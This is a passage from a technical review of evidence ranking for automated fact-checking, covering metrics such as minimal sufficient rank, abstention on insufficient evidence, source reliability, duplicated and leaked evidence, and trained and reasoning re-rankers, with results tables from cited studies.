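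*Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) concludes that existing re-rankers can filter evidence but can't combine it. All the re-rankers it tested were good at avoiding redundant and conflicting passages but weaker at combining complementary ones. In its question-answering test, the average answer score was 19.9 without re-ranking, 21.1 with a BGE re-ranker and 27.7 with the paper's own model, which selects passages as a set. The set model also kept fewer than three passages per question, compared with BGE's five. The set model is much larger than BGE, which may explain some of the gain, but Rearank, an ordinary re-ranker of nearly the same size as the set model, scored only 22.7.

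### Ranking so that a reader can stop early

In the fares example, a reader who works down the list has to read all five passages before the claim is settled. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, turn this into a task and a measure. A system receives a claim and a list of candidate sentences and puts them in order. The minimal sufficient rank, MSR, is the earliest point at which the sentences read so far include a set that proves or disproves the claim. The ideal rank, IMSR, is the lowest MSR that any ordering could achieve. The score for one claim is

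$$\frac{1}{\text{MSR}-\text{IMSR}+1}$$

and the average over all claims is the system's mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Subtracting the ideal rank means that a system loses nothing on a claim that really needs three sentences.

Alt and colleagues illustrate the measure with the claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in New York City. The first sentence identifies the band as Forevermore, and the third gives its home as Indianapolis. The reader needs three sentences to reject the claim, but those two would have been enough, so the score is 1/(3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5. The fares ranking scores 1/(5 − 2 + 1) = 0.25.

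They built a test of 1,000 claims from FEVER, HoVer (claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and WiCE (sentences from Wikipedia with evidence from web pages). They compared two ways of ranking sentences with a language model. In one-shot ranking, the model orders all the sentences at once. In incremental ranking, it first picks the sentence with the clearest evidence, then repeatedly picks the one that adds most to those already chosen. The table shows MRR by the size of the smallest sufficient set.

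| Method | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 3 or more | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Entailment model | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| ReasonRank-7B, a trained re-ranker | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, incremental | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it had to find one sentence, and looking at the earlier choices made little difference. It gained seven to nine points by choosing incrementally when it had to find two or more, as one would expect if part of the difficulty is recognising what is still missing.

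The entailment model did worst, although it seems the best suited to fact-checking because it is trained to decide whether one text supports or contradicts another. Alt and colleagues suspect that a sentence that proves only part of a claim gets low scores for both support and contradiction, and so ranks below sentences that happen to score slightly higher. If so, replacing a relevance score with a support score would fix the ranking for claims that one passage can settle and make it worse for the others.

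More recent models narrow the gap. On half of the claims, which were easier on average, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.83 when choosing sentences incrementally. The reasoning version of the open model Qwen3-235B scored only 0.63, largely because it often failed to name the next sentence. Incremental ranking also requires many model calls, one per sentence, and the WiCE claims have 42 candidate sentences on average.

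Alt and colleagues then had five computer science students check 100 claims. In one condition, the students read down GPT-4o's incremental ranking and could stop whenever they liked. In the other, they saw a fixed selection made by a language model.

| | Ranked list | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

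Most of the difference comes from claims the students couldn't decide. Students given the fixed selection couldn't ask for more when it left something out, so the freedom to keep reading may explain the result as much as the quality of the ranking does. Every claim in the test also had a sufficient set of passages among its candidates, which isn't true of web searches.

### Evidence spread over several sentences

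The same decline appears when a system has to find the evidence sentences in a longer document. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people. It checked claims in each article's introduction against the rest of the article, and claims in the rest of the article against the cited sources. GPT-4o mini selected up to three sentences that together gave the strongest evidence for or against each claim. On a small sample, it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

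They then searched for those sentences with ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model. The paper's column headings for these results are in the wrong order, because they put recall at 10 below recall at 5, which is impossible. The columns below use the only order consistent with the numbers. Scores are out of 100.

| Evidence sentences | Introduction: recall at 10 | Introduction: nDCG@5 | Rest of article: recall at 10 | Rest of article: nDCG@5 |
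|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9 | 72.4 | 91.9 | 75.8 |
| 2 | 68.4 | 52.8 | 79.7 | 59.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 66.0 | 46.0 |

For claims from the introduction, recall at 10 falls by nearly half when the evidence is three sentences instead of one. Walden and colleagues suggest that each sentence may support the claim only weakly until a reader combines it with the others. But some of the claims may just be vaguer. An annotator who finds no single convincing sentence is likely to mark three partial matches, which are harder for any search method to find.

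Longer passages would help only a little. When the evidence for a claim consists of several sentences, those sentences are on average 8.7 sentences apart in the cited sources and 14.6 apart in the articles.

Walden and colleagues also had Rank1, a re-ranker that reasons about each sentence before scoring it, reorder BM25's top ten. This raised nDCG@5 from 49.9 to 60.6 for claims from the introduction and from 61.7 to 73.0 for the others, overtaking ColBERTv2 in both cases. Rank1 scores passages one at a time, so a large part of the ranking problem can be fixed without comparing them with each other. The averages mix claims that need one sentence with claims that need three. Rank1 also couldn't recover evidence outside BM25's top ten, which was a third of the evidence for claims from the introduction.

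### Recognising that something is missing

When the ranking fails, the model that gives the verdict can still avoid an unsupported one by answering "not enough information". In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether models do this. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to give verdicts and selected claims that all three had judged correctly. They then used software to delete a sentence from the evidence, or an optional part of a sentence, such as a date, and had the models judge the claim again.

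For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence would still show that he revised the screenplay, but not that he did so heavily.

Human annotators judged whether the evidence was still sufficient after part of it was removed. In 1,000 cases where all three models considered it sufficient, the annotators disagreed 430 times. In 1,000 cases where all three considered it insufficient, the annotators agreed 972 times. The models therefore erred mostly by giving a verdict without enough evidence. They detected a missing adverb in only 21% of cases and a missing date in 63%. The hardest cases were HoVer claims whose evidence had lost a whole sentence, where the models wrongly agreed that the evidence was sufficient in 156 of 200 cases.

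Later language models read much better but have a similar fault. Joren and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often made mistakes or abstained even with sufficient text. Models can recognise insufficient text when that is a separate task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a definition of sufficiency and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

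The leading models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text, partly from what they had learned in training. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) accounts for this by measuring a text's sufficiency as how often a particular model answers correctly with it, so the same text can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. This measure is sensible for deciding whether a model should search again, but less suitable for grading evidence in a fact-check, because a reader can't check what a model learned in training.

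The examples used in training can also leave a model unable to recognise insufficient evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a verdict model on scientific claims, with only a placeholder as the evidence in its "not enough information" examples. The model learned to recognise the placeholder perfectly, but it recognised none of the 54 test cases in which the evidence was on topic but incomplete. When trained on unrelated passages instead, it recognised 22% of these cases and labelled 57% as supported. Training on insufficient passages that shared many words with the claim raised recognition to 69%. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B did well on such cases without further training, but failed in the same way after training on placeholders.

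*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested instructions to abstain on small language models, giving them five passages per question. In one version the answer was missing, and in another it was replaced with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Systems can also abstain too readily. In 33 of 34 wrong "not enough information" verdicts that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the system had the complete evidence.

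The failure on misleading passages isn't surprising, because a passage with a false answer counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model can reject such a passage only by using its own knowledge or by comparing it with other sources.

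## Unreliable sources, conflicting pages and verdicts already published

A passage can clearly support or refute a claim and still be wrong. In a 100-word passage with no other words from the claim, the diesel dealer's two-sentence denial of the Norvale ban gets a BM25 score of 5.96, compared with 3.47 for the council minutes that contradict it. The denial would get the same score if the council had published it, because BM25 doesn't take the source into account.

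Developers can include the publisher's name in a neural re-ranker's input, just as they include the page title, but training a model to predict relevance is unlikely to teach it which publishers are trustworthy.

### Lists, page features and a model's own judgement

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to look up the website on a list. Hagström and colleagues checked DRUID's passages against Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets. They counted a passage as unreliable if its website was listed as a questionable source, satire, or a promoter of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. This applied to 3.5% of the passages, but another 26% came from websites with no rating, so the true share could be as high as about 30%. In DRUID+, which keeps lower-ranked pages, 5% were unreliable and 34% had no rating.

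A list of news outlets is unlikely to include Norvale's council, the diesel dealer or the forum. Social media is a particular problem. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares the sources cited in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, with those cited in notes written by a language model. Five platforms, including X, YouTube and Reddit, made up 29% of the unrated links in the model's notes and 42% of those in people's notes. A single rating for all of YouTube would mean little, since its accounts may belong to health ministries or hoaxers.

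A classifier can instead judge the text of a page, which also works for websites that nobody has rated. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) collected 91,632 articles in three classes: credible, unreliable and leaked, meaning taken from fact-checking sites. They trained a network called EVVER-Net on this collection to flag unreliable and leaked evidence in short and long texts. They then examined five widely used fact-checking datasets and found worrying amounts of both kinds of evidence in some of them. Such a classifier judges how a text reads, so it could presumably miss a false report written in the style of a news agency.

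The language model that reads the passages can also judge their reliability. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) first have the model write down what it already knows about a question. The model then groups its own passage with the retrieved ones according to whether they agree, proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable answer. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 questions with ten Google results each, the retrieved text and the model's memory led to different answers in 19.2% of cases. The retrieved text was right in 52.6% of those conflicts and the memory in 47.4%, which is a good reason to use both.

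The model's memory is less useful for a rumour that began yesterday, because its training data doesn't cover it. The source labels in *Astute RAG* also only show whether a passage was retrieved or generated by the model, so they don't distinguish a ministry's page from a blog.

### Pages that contradict each other

A fact-checker needs a way to judge sources because pages often disagree. For 451 of the 1,329 claims in DRUID, about a third, at least one passage supports the claim and another refutes it.

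| Source of the claims | Claims | Claims with conflicting passages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Your Fact | 220 | 112 | 51% |
| Fact Crescendo | 156 | 61 | 39% |
| Factly | 180 | 65 | 36% |
| Science Feedback | 220 | 77 | 35% |
| PolitiFact | 220 | 70 | 32% |
| FactCheckNI | 109 | 25 | 23% |
| Borderlines | 224 | 41 | 18% |

These counts cover no more than five passages per claim, so a longer list of results would probably contain more conflicts. Some of the 451 may be annotation errors, since the annotators didn't always agree about which passages settle a claim.

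Two pages can also disagree without either being unreliable. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, give examples from web searches. Two pages differ on whether coral snakes live in Africa because one describes Old World species, which do, and the other describes American ones. A page's answer on whether Florida panthers are close to extinction depends on when it was written. Two pages on artificial sweeteners for diabetics reach opposite conclusions because they discuss different sweeteners. A list of trusted websites can't resolve these conflicts.

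### What makes a model side with one page

Wan and colleagues tested which of two conflicting web pages a language model would follow. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they kept the 512-token passage most relevant to the question. They then gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer the question using only that text.

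A paragraph's win rate is the share of such contests in which the model's answer matched the paragraph's position. For example, a "yes" paragraph paired with six opposing paragraphs, in both orders, takes part in twelve contests, and if the model answers "yes" in nine of them, the win rate is 0.75. The Llama 2 test covered 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

Win rates rose with the similarity between paragraph and question for every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. To test for causation, Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" paragraphs. Adding "The following text is about the question" and then the question itself raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no effect or lowered it.

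If the re-ranker and the model that writes the verdict both favour passages that repeat the claim, the model is unlikely to correct the re-ranker. But caution is needed because the paragraphs came without a web address, date or publisher, so the models couldn't have taken the source into account. The models also date from 2023, and *MillStone* (2025) criticises the prompts as likely to bias the answers.

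Later tests only partly agree with the earlier study. On DRUID, Hagström and colleagues measured how far a passage moved Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B towards the verdict it supports. References to outside sources again made little difference, but the number of words shared with the claim hardly mattered either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgements with cases where an argument did or didn't persuade a person. The models gave more weight than people did to topical overlap, but also to signs of credibility.

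Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose which value was right. The invented subjects ensured that the models had no memories to draw on. The study measures source preference as

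$$SP=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

where *P*(*A*) is the probability the model gives to the value in the first table, *C* is the pair of tables without sources and *C'* is the same pair with a source named for each. If a model gives the first value 50% without sources and 62% once a government agency is named for it and a social media user for the other, the preference is 12 points.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side an advantage in numbers. The last column shows how far the average preference moved.

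| Social media evidence against one government table | Movement in points |
|---|---|
| the same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| the same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
| one table, with both users named as its source | 6.2 |

All 13 models switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once under two users' names, the models kept to the government version. Repeating the table had far more effect than naming a second user.

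This makes duplicates dangerous in fact-checking. In the earlier bus fare example, a re-ranker filled its top three places with copies of one report. If three copies of the Norvale forum post reach the final model along with the council minutes, the model may give more weight to the number of copies than to the council's authority.

An instruction to judge the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it. Schuster and colleagues also trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. The researchers note that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment. This is harder on the web, where a system has to distinguish a copied report from an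 independent one that confirms it.

The models also rarely abstained. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, even though the name of the source was the only basis for choosing between the two values.

Machine-written pages may have an advantage too. Tan and colleagues (2024), whom Schuster and colleagues cite, found that language models favour generated text over retrieved text when the two conflict. That finding concerns the model that reads the passages, so it doesn't establish that a re-ranker would place a machine-written page higher. A fluent page that repeats a rumour's wording might rank higher simply because of the shared words.

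### Retrieval that makes the verdict worse

Unreliable evidence can do more harm than no evidence. For *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Google to collect Reddit posts about 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that PolitiFact had checked. Five language models judged each claim true or false, first from memory and then with the posts that an embedding search ranked highest.

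| Model | Accuracy without posts | With one post | With five posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% |

Every model did worse with the posts than without them. The chance of retrieving at least one misleading post rose from 21% with one post to 45% with five. But three of the models did slightly better with five posts than with one, presumably because the extra posts also brought useful information.

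The test puts retrieval at a disadvantage because all the evidence comes from a discussion forum and the claims are old and famous enough that the models could have seen PolitiFact's verdicts in training. Zeng and colleagues labeled a post "misleading" if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict after reading it. Accuracy fell to between 28% and 46% when the models received only such posts, but those posts were chosen because they had misled a similar model.

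### Evidence that gives the verdict away

Fact-checking sites are among the most reliable sources in DRUID, but they create a different problem when testing a system. They supply 41% of DRUID's passages, and about half of all passages appeared after the claim. Summaries that the team added make up 17% of the passages, but fact-checking sites still supply about 29% of the passages that the search found.

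A passage that reveals an existing verdict is leaked evidence. If a system checking a claim from 2022 finds PolitiFact's article on it, headed "False", it can give the right verdict without weighing any other evidence. It will find no such article about a rumour from this morning, because nobody has checked the rumour yet. Its score on the 2022 claims therefore overstates how well it will do on new ones. The WikiLeaks claim has this problem, since only fact-checks settled it.

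Leaked fact-checks also affect the ranking. A fact-check usually repeats the claim's words and gives a verdict on it, so word matching and neural re-rankers both appear to perform better on claims that already have one.

Once a fact-check is in the prompt, the model also tends to follow it. Hagström and colleagues found that Llama and Pythia were more likely to accept a refutation from a fact-checking site than one from elsewhere. They suggest this is because fact-checks are more assertive and address the claim more directly.

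*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) explains that misinformation tends to spread when reliable information is scarce, so the page that would refute a claim may not exist yet. The paper holds that realistic evidence must be enough to refute the claim and must not come from an existing fact-check. None of the datasets it surveys meets both conditions. In its experiments, models trained on a large fact-checking dataset relied on evidence leaked from existing fact-checks.

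Newer datasets can do better. In a comparison by Hagström and colleagues, AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of real claims with web evidence, meets both conditions.

Domain and date filters both miss some leaked verdicts. A newspaper report on a PolitiFact verdict passes a filter that blocks fact-checking sites, and a date filter fails if a publisher has updated an old page without changing its date. EVVER-Net's third class, for text from fact-checks, is meant to recognise leaks from their wording.

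### When an old verdict is the right evidence

When a politician repeats a claim or a hoax returns, a system should find the existing fact-check. That fact-check counts as leaked evidence only in a test of how the system handles new claims.

Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts!*, measured how much easier the search becomes. They used claims checked by the British organisation Full Fact, some of them rewritten in the style of social media posts or with added emotion. One collection held Full Fact's own articles, split into short chunks. The other held the text of the sources that those articles cite, without links to social media or to the origin of the claim. The best search method, an embedding model built on a language model, had these chances of putting at least one right chunk in the top ten:

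| Style of the claim | Searching the fact-checks | Searching the cited sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100% | 68% |
| Social media post | 100% | 65% |
| Emotional post | 100% | 64% |

The system found none of the right sources for about a third of the claims once the fact-checks were removed. The second collection was still much easier to search than the web, because a journalist had already chosen everything in it. However, only the sources cited for a particular claim counted as right, so the search may have found some useful evidence that was scored as wrong.

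Russo and colleagues built the second collection on the advice of about 20 professional fact-checkers, who said they consult Google's index of published fact-checks or fixed lists of reputable websites rather than search the open web. They have therefore largely decided which sources to trust before any ranking begins, and a relevance score does less damage when every candidate comes from a respectable source.

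The 20 were collaborators on a project, not a representative sample. An automated system that uses a fixed list may miss the small council website that holds the only proof. An old verdict can also become outdated. For example, the Wisconsin claim about how many people are on unemployment benefits "now" could be true one year and false the next.

### Ranking for more than similarity

A re-ranker can also learn from a different target. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that people who believe something false word their searches as if it were true. Someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours will get pages that match the question, including pages by people who share that belief. Using a false claim as a search query causes the same problem.

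Their system, CoRM-RAG, trains a cross-encoder to prefer passages that lead a language model to the right answer even when the question is misleading. For each question, another model writes several distorted versions. Some presuppose a wrong name, others assume a false fact, such as that Everest is the shortest peak in the Himalayas, and others add a sentence on an unrelated topic. A language model then answers each version with the help of one passage. The passage's score is

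$$s_d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[M(\tilde{x}^{(k)},d)=y\right]$$

Here *x̃*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is the *k*-th distorted question, *M* is the language model, *d* is the passage and *y* is the right answer. A passage that leads to the right answer for four of five versions of the question scores 0.8. The cross-encoder learns to predict these scores, so in use it needs only one pass per passage.

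Liu and colleagues tested CoRM-RAG on 3,610 distorted versions of questions from Natural Questions. For 2,728 of them, the first 100 search results included a passage with the answer. CoRM-RAG ranked such a passage first for 48.3% of these questions, compared with 36.5% for an ordinary cross-encoder. The next table shows how often a small language model, Qwen3-8B, then answered correctly. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

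| Re-ranker | Plain questions | Distorted questions | TruthfulQA | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO | 46.1% | 40.9% | 35.5% | 0.21 s |
| Cross-encoder trained on distorted questions | 54.3% | 48.0% | 45.8% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.0% | 46.5% | about 20 s |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 47.0% | 0.215 s |

More than half of the gain on distorted questions came from the training examples, since the second cross-encoder learned from the same kind of data with a simpler method. On TruthfulQA, which uses real-world misconceptions, the two models differ by only 1.2 points.

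The gains may not carry over to new kinds of error. When Liu and colleagues excluded questions with a wrong name from training, accuracy on such questions fell from 50.2% to 45.4%, even though the model still trained on the other distortions. CoRM-RAG also learns which passages steer a model to a known answer, not which sources are reliable, and a confident false passage from a professional-looking site could resemble those passages.

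CoRM-RAG can also refuse to answer when no passage scores above a threshold. When it answered only the half of the distorted questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 78%. For a fact-checker, that would mean sending the other half to a person.

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks each new piece of a document for contradictions with similar pieces already in the collection. If GPT-4o mini flags two pieces as conflicting, a person decides which to keep. When a question comes in, the system checks the five highest-ranked pieces against one another and attaches a warning to the answer if any of them conflict.

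On 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, the first check found 67.4%, including 75% of the explicit ones but only 54% of those that required some reasoning. In a separate test, the team uploaded PDF documents together with altered versions in which some answers had changed. An altered passage reached the final model for 85% of the 200 affected questions without the check and 18% with it. Adding the altered versions lowered accuracy on those questions from 66.5% to 61.0%. The check raised it to 63.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with 200 questions. The simulated person who resolved the conflicts always knew which version was right.

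A system that searches the live web can't clean its collection in advance, so it would depend on the second check. That check found 65% of the conflicts among the top five pieces, and 69% of its warnings were correct. It got much worse with longer passages. On pairs built from Wikipedia, it found 86% of contradictions when the new passage contained one claim and 52% when it contained six. DRUID's passages, which join up to three extracts from a page, often contain several claims.

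Zahweh and colleagues also report that, in the PDF documents, the first check typically missed pairs of passages that were identical except for one name or number. GPT-4o mini detected the difference but treated it as unimportant, although disputes in fact-checking are often entirely about a single name or number.

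## Prompting and training re-rankers to recognise evidence

How a re-ranker scores passages depends on its training and instructions. Most re-rankers were trained on search questions from collections such as MS MARCO. A passage can't contradict a question, which asserts nothing, but the best evidence about a claim may contradict it in different words. For example, "Norvale's council rejected the proposal, and the old fleet stayed in service" shares only the town's name with the claim about diesel buses.

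Sriram and colleagues measured this difference in wording on 200 examples from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with web evidence. On a ROUGE scale from 0 to 1, the query's overlap was 0.11 with the closest passage from the annotators' evidence and 0.25 with the passage a general search model ranked first. Some of the annotators' evidence was about a related person or organisation that neither the claim nor the question mentioned.

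Developers still use re-rankers trained on search questions. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues used a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO to rank their fact-checking evidence.

### Asking whether the claim is accurate

The easiest remedy is to change the query. In their main test on DRUID, Hagström and colleagues used only the claim as the query for each re-ranker. In another version, the query began "Is the following claim accurate?" and then gave the claimant's name and the claim. The scores are P@1.

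| Re-ranker | Claim alone | Question, claimant and claim |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cohere | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Jina turbo | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Jina base | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| BGE | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.83 |

With the new query, GPT-4o's lead over BM25 grew from 7 points to 15. BM25 now ranks a non-gold passage first for 32 claims in 100 and GPT-4o for 17, so GPT-4o removes nearly half of BM25's errors, up from a fifth. The earlier finding that re-rankers barely beat BM25 on DRUID was therefore partly due to the query.

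The finding persists, though. Cohere still leads BM25 by one point and the two Jina models by four, on a test with a margin of error of about three points. GPT-4o, one of the two slowest models in the timing test, gained the most. Even GPT-4o ranks an insufficient passage first for one claim in six, although it chooses from only about four passages and about half of them are gold.

It is also unclear whether the new query helps with distractors. With the bare claim as the query, GPT-4o scored 0.32 on the fifth of claims where a distractor had a clear lead in shared words and 0.83 on the rest. Its new overall score could come from the first group rising to about 0.83 while the rest stayed the same, or from the rest rising to about 0.96 while the first group stayed at 0.32. Hagström and colleagues don't report the new scores for each group.

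They also did not test the question and the claimant's name separately. BM25 can't follow an instruction, so if its two-point gain is more than chance, it comes from matching the added words. Fact-checks, which are common in DRUID, often include the claimant's name and the word "claim". A query about accuracy may also lead a re-ranker to favour passages that contain a verdict, which DRUID counts as gold. The gain could be smaller for a new rumour that nobody has checked.

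### Training on evidence for claims

Prompting can only use what a model has already learned. In 2024, Sriram and colleagues instead trained a model for the task, the Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker (CFR). They started from Contriever, a 110-million-parameter embedding model that encodes the query and passage separately. Each query was a claim followed by one of the questions that AVeriTeC's annotators had written about it, such as "How was REGN-COV2 developed?" for the claim about Donald Trump's COVID-19 treatment.

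Training requires good and bad passages for each question. The annotators' own evidence is incomplete, because they chose one article per question and other pages may answer it too. Comparing the words of answers also fails. One answer about military rule in Nigeria gave the two periods and another gave the total of 29 years as well, and their ROUGE score was only 0.22. Sriram and colleagues therefore produced labels like this:

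1. BM25 picked ten passages from the web results and five from the annotators' article.
2. GPT-4 decided whether each passage contained information that supports an answer to the question. A yes made the passage a positive example and a no made it a negative one.
3. GPT-4 also answered the question from each passage alone. LERC, a model trained to score whether two answers mean the same, compared a shortened version of that answer with the annotators' answer. Passages that scored above 0.7 joined the positive examples.

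The original plan for CFR was to use passages with low LERC scores as negative examples. But in a manual check of ten cases, people preferred a supposedly negative passage in four, so CFR's negatives come only from GPT-4's decisions. The final training set had 1,229 questions, with an average of 5.6 positive and 8.4 negative passages each.

Contrastive training then moves the query's embedding closer to the positive passages and away from the negative ones. For a query *y* and a positive passage *d*<sup>+</sup>, it raises the value

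$$p=\frac{e^{f(y,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(y,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{f(y,d^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *f* is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the sum runs over the negative passages, and the temperature *τ* sets how much small differences in similarity affect *p*. The usual loss is −ln *p*. Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and the similarity to the claim is 0.6 for the Norvale council minutes and 0.7 for the forum post. Then *p* is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.8 and 0.5, *p* rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

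Sriram and colleagues tested the result on 200 AVeriTeC examples, using scraped web pages. GPT-4 judged whether the top passage was relevant. The last column shows verdict accuracy.

| Ranking model | Top passage relevant | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Contriever | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Contriever trained on MS MARCO | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Contriever trained on the annotators' passages | 0.51 | 0.53 |
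| CFR | 0.62 | 0.60 |

CFR's verdicts were six points better than those of the model it started from, but only one point (two examples) better than those of the version trained on ordinary search questions. The gain in relevance is larger, but GPT-4 judged relevance with the same prompt that produced the training labels, which favours CFR. Training on the annotators' passages didn't help, perhaps because many of them share few words with the query or depend on facts the query doesn't mention.

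Results on other datasets were similar. On FEVER claims, which the team checked with Bing instead of Wikipedia, CFR raised verdict accuracy from 0.58 to 0.63, and the MS MARCO version reached 0.61. On ClaimDecomp, a set of complex political claims, both raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.34.

Training CFR took about three hours of processor time, and GPT-4 also processed about 18,000 passages for the training. CFR needs no more compute to rank passages than other embedding models of its size.

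### Training since 2024

CFR dates from a period when researchers used GPT-4 to label data for much smaller models, whereas later projects train larger models to judge evidence directly. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific writing, trains its re-rankers on about 430,000 pairs of a claim and a piece of text or an image. The re-rankers are prompted to judge whether the document provides supporting evidence for the claim. A fact-checker would have to change that question, because the right answer is no for a passage that disproves the claim, and fact-checkers need those passages too. CoRM-RAG instead trains on whether a passage leads a model to the right answer when the question is distorted.

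Trained pipelines still don't reliably beat word matching on web evidence. Usmanova and colleagues compared TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, with one of the leading entries in a 2025 fact-checking contest, which combined embedding search with a neural re-ranker. On AVeriTeC, TF-IDF had a recall at 5 of 0.126, compared with 0.077 for the neural system. At 20 results, the neural system had the higher recall, 0.169 against 0.126 for TF-IDF, so it found more of the evidence but ranked it lower.

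### Re-rankers that reason first

Some re-rankers write out their reasoning before they score a passage or order a list. In principle, such a model can work out how the Norvale council minutes connect to the claim before ranking them. On multi-sentence evidence for Wikipedia claims, the reasoning re-ranker Rank1 clearly improved on BM25's order.

*Re³Rank* (2026) has a language model reason about the question, then ranks the whole list of passages using the model's retrieval heads, parts of its attention mechanism that respond to useful text. On Natural Questions, the four-billion-parameter version raised recall at 5 from 72.5% to 78.7% but recall at 1 only from 25.8% to 27.4%. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, raised recall at 5 to 75.8% but lowered recall at 1 to 23.0%. The method is therefore more useful to a system that passes on five passages than to one that relies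 on the top passage.

Ordinary re-rankers pass on only the order of the passages, which doesn't show whether the top one is any good. The re-ranker in *Verbal-R3* (2026) also gives each passage a relevance score from 1 to 5, and the answering model can search again if the results are insufficient. A fact-checking model could use such scores to detect when a search has found no good passages.

Reasoning takes extra compute because the model has to generate text. A model that judges passages one at a time, as Rank1 does, has to reason once for every candidate. With ReasonRank-7B, Alt and colleagues limited this by filtering the candidate sentences down to 20 and then ordering those in one step. *Re³Rank*'s questions have clean Wikipedia evidence, and the 2025 test on DRUID didn't include a re-ranker trained to reason, so it is unknown how much reasoning would help with distractors from the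 web.

### Searching with an invented fact-check

A system can also change the query, rather than the re-ranker, so that it resembles the evidence. In *HerO at AVeriTeC*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write eight short fact-checking passages for each claim. Invented details are acceptable because the system uses the passages only for searching. For the Norvale claim, a passage might mention a council vote, a start date and electric buses, terms that the real minutes could contain but the claim doesn't.

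The system adds the invented passages to the claim and uses BM25 to collect 10,000 sentences from the web pages supplied for the contest. It then re-ranks these sentences by their similarity to an average embedding:

$$v=\frac{g(c)+g(d_1)+\cdots+g(d_N)}{N+1}$$

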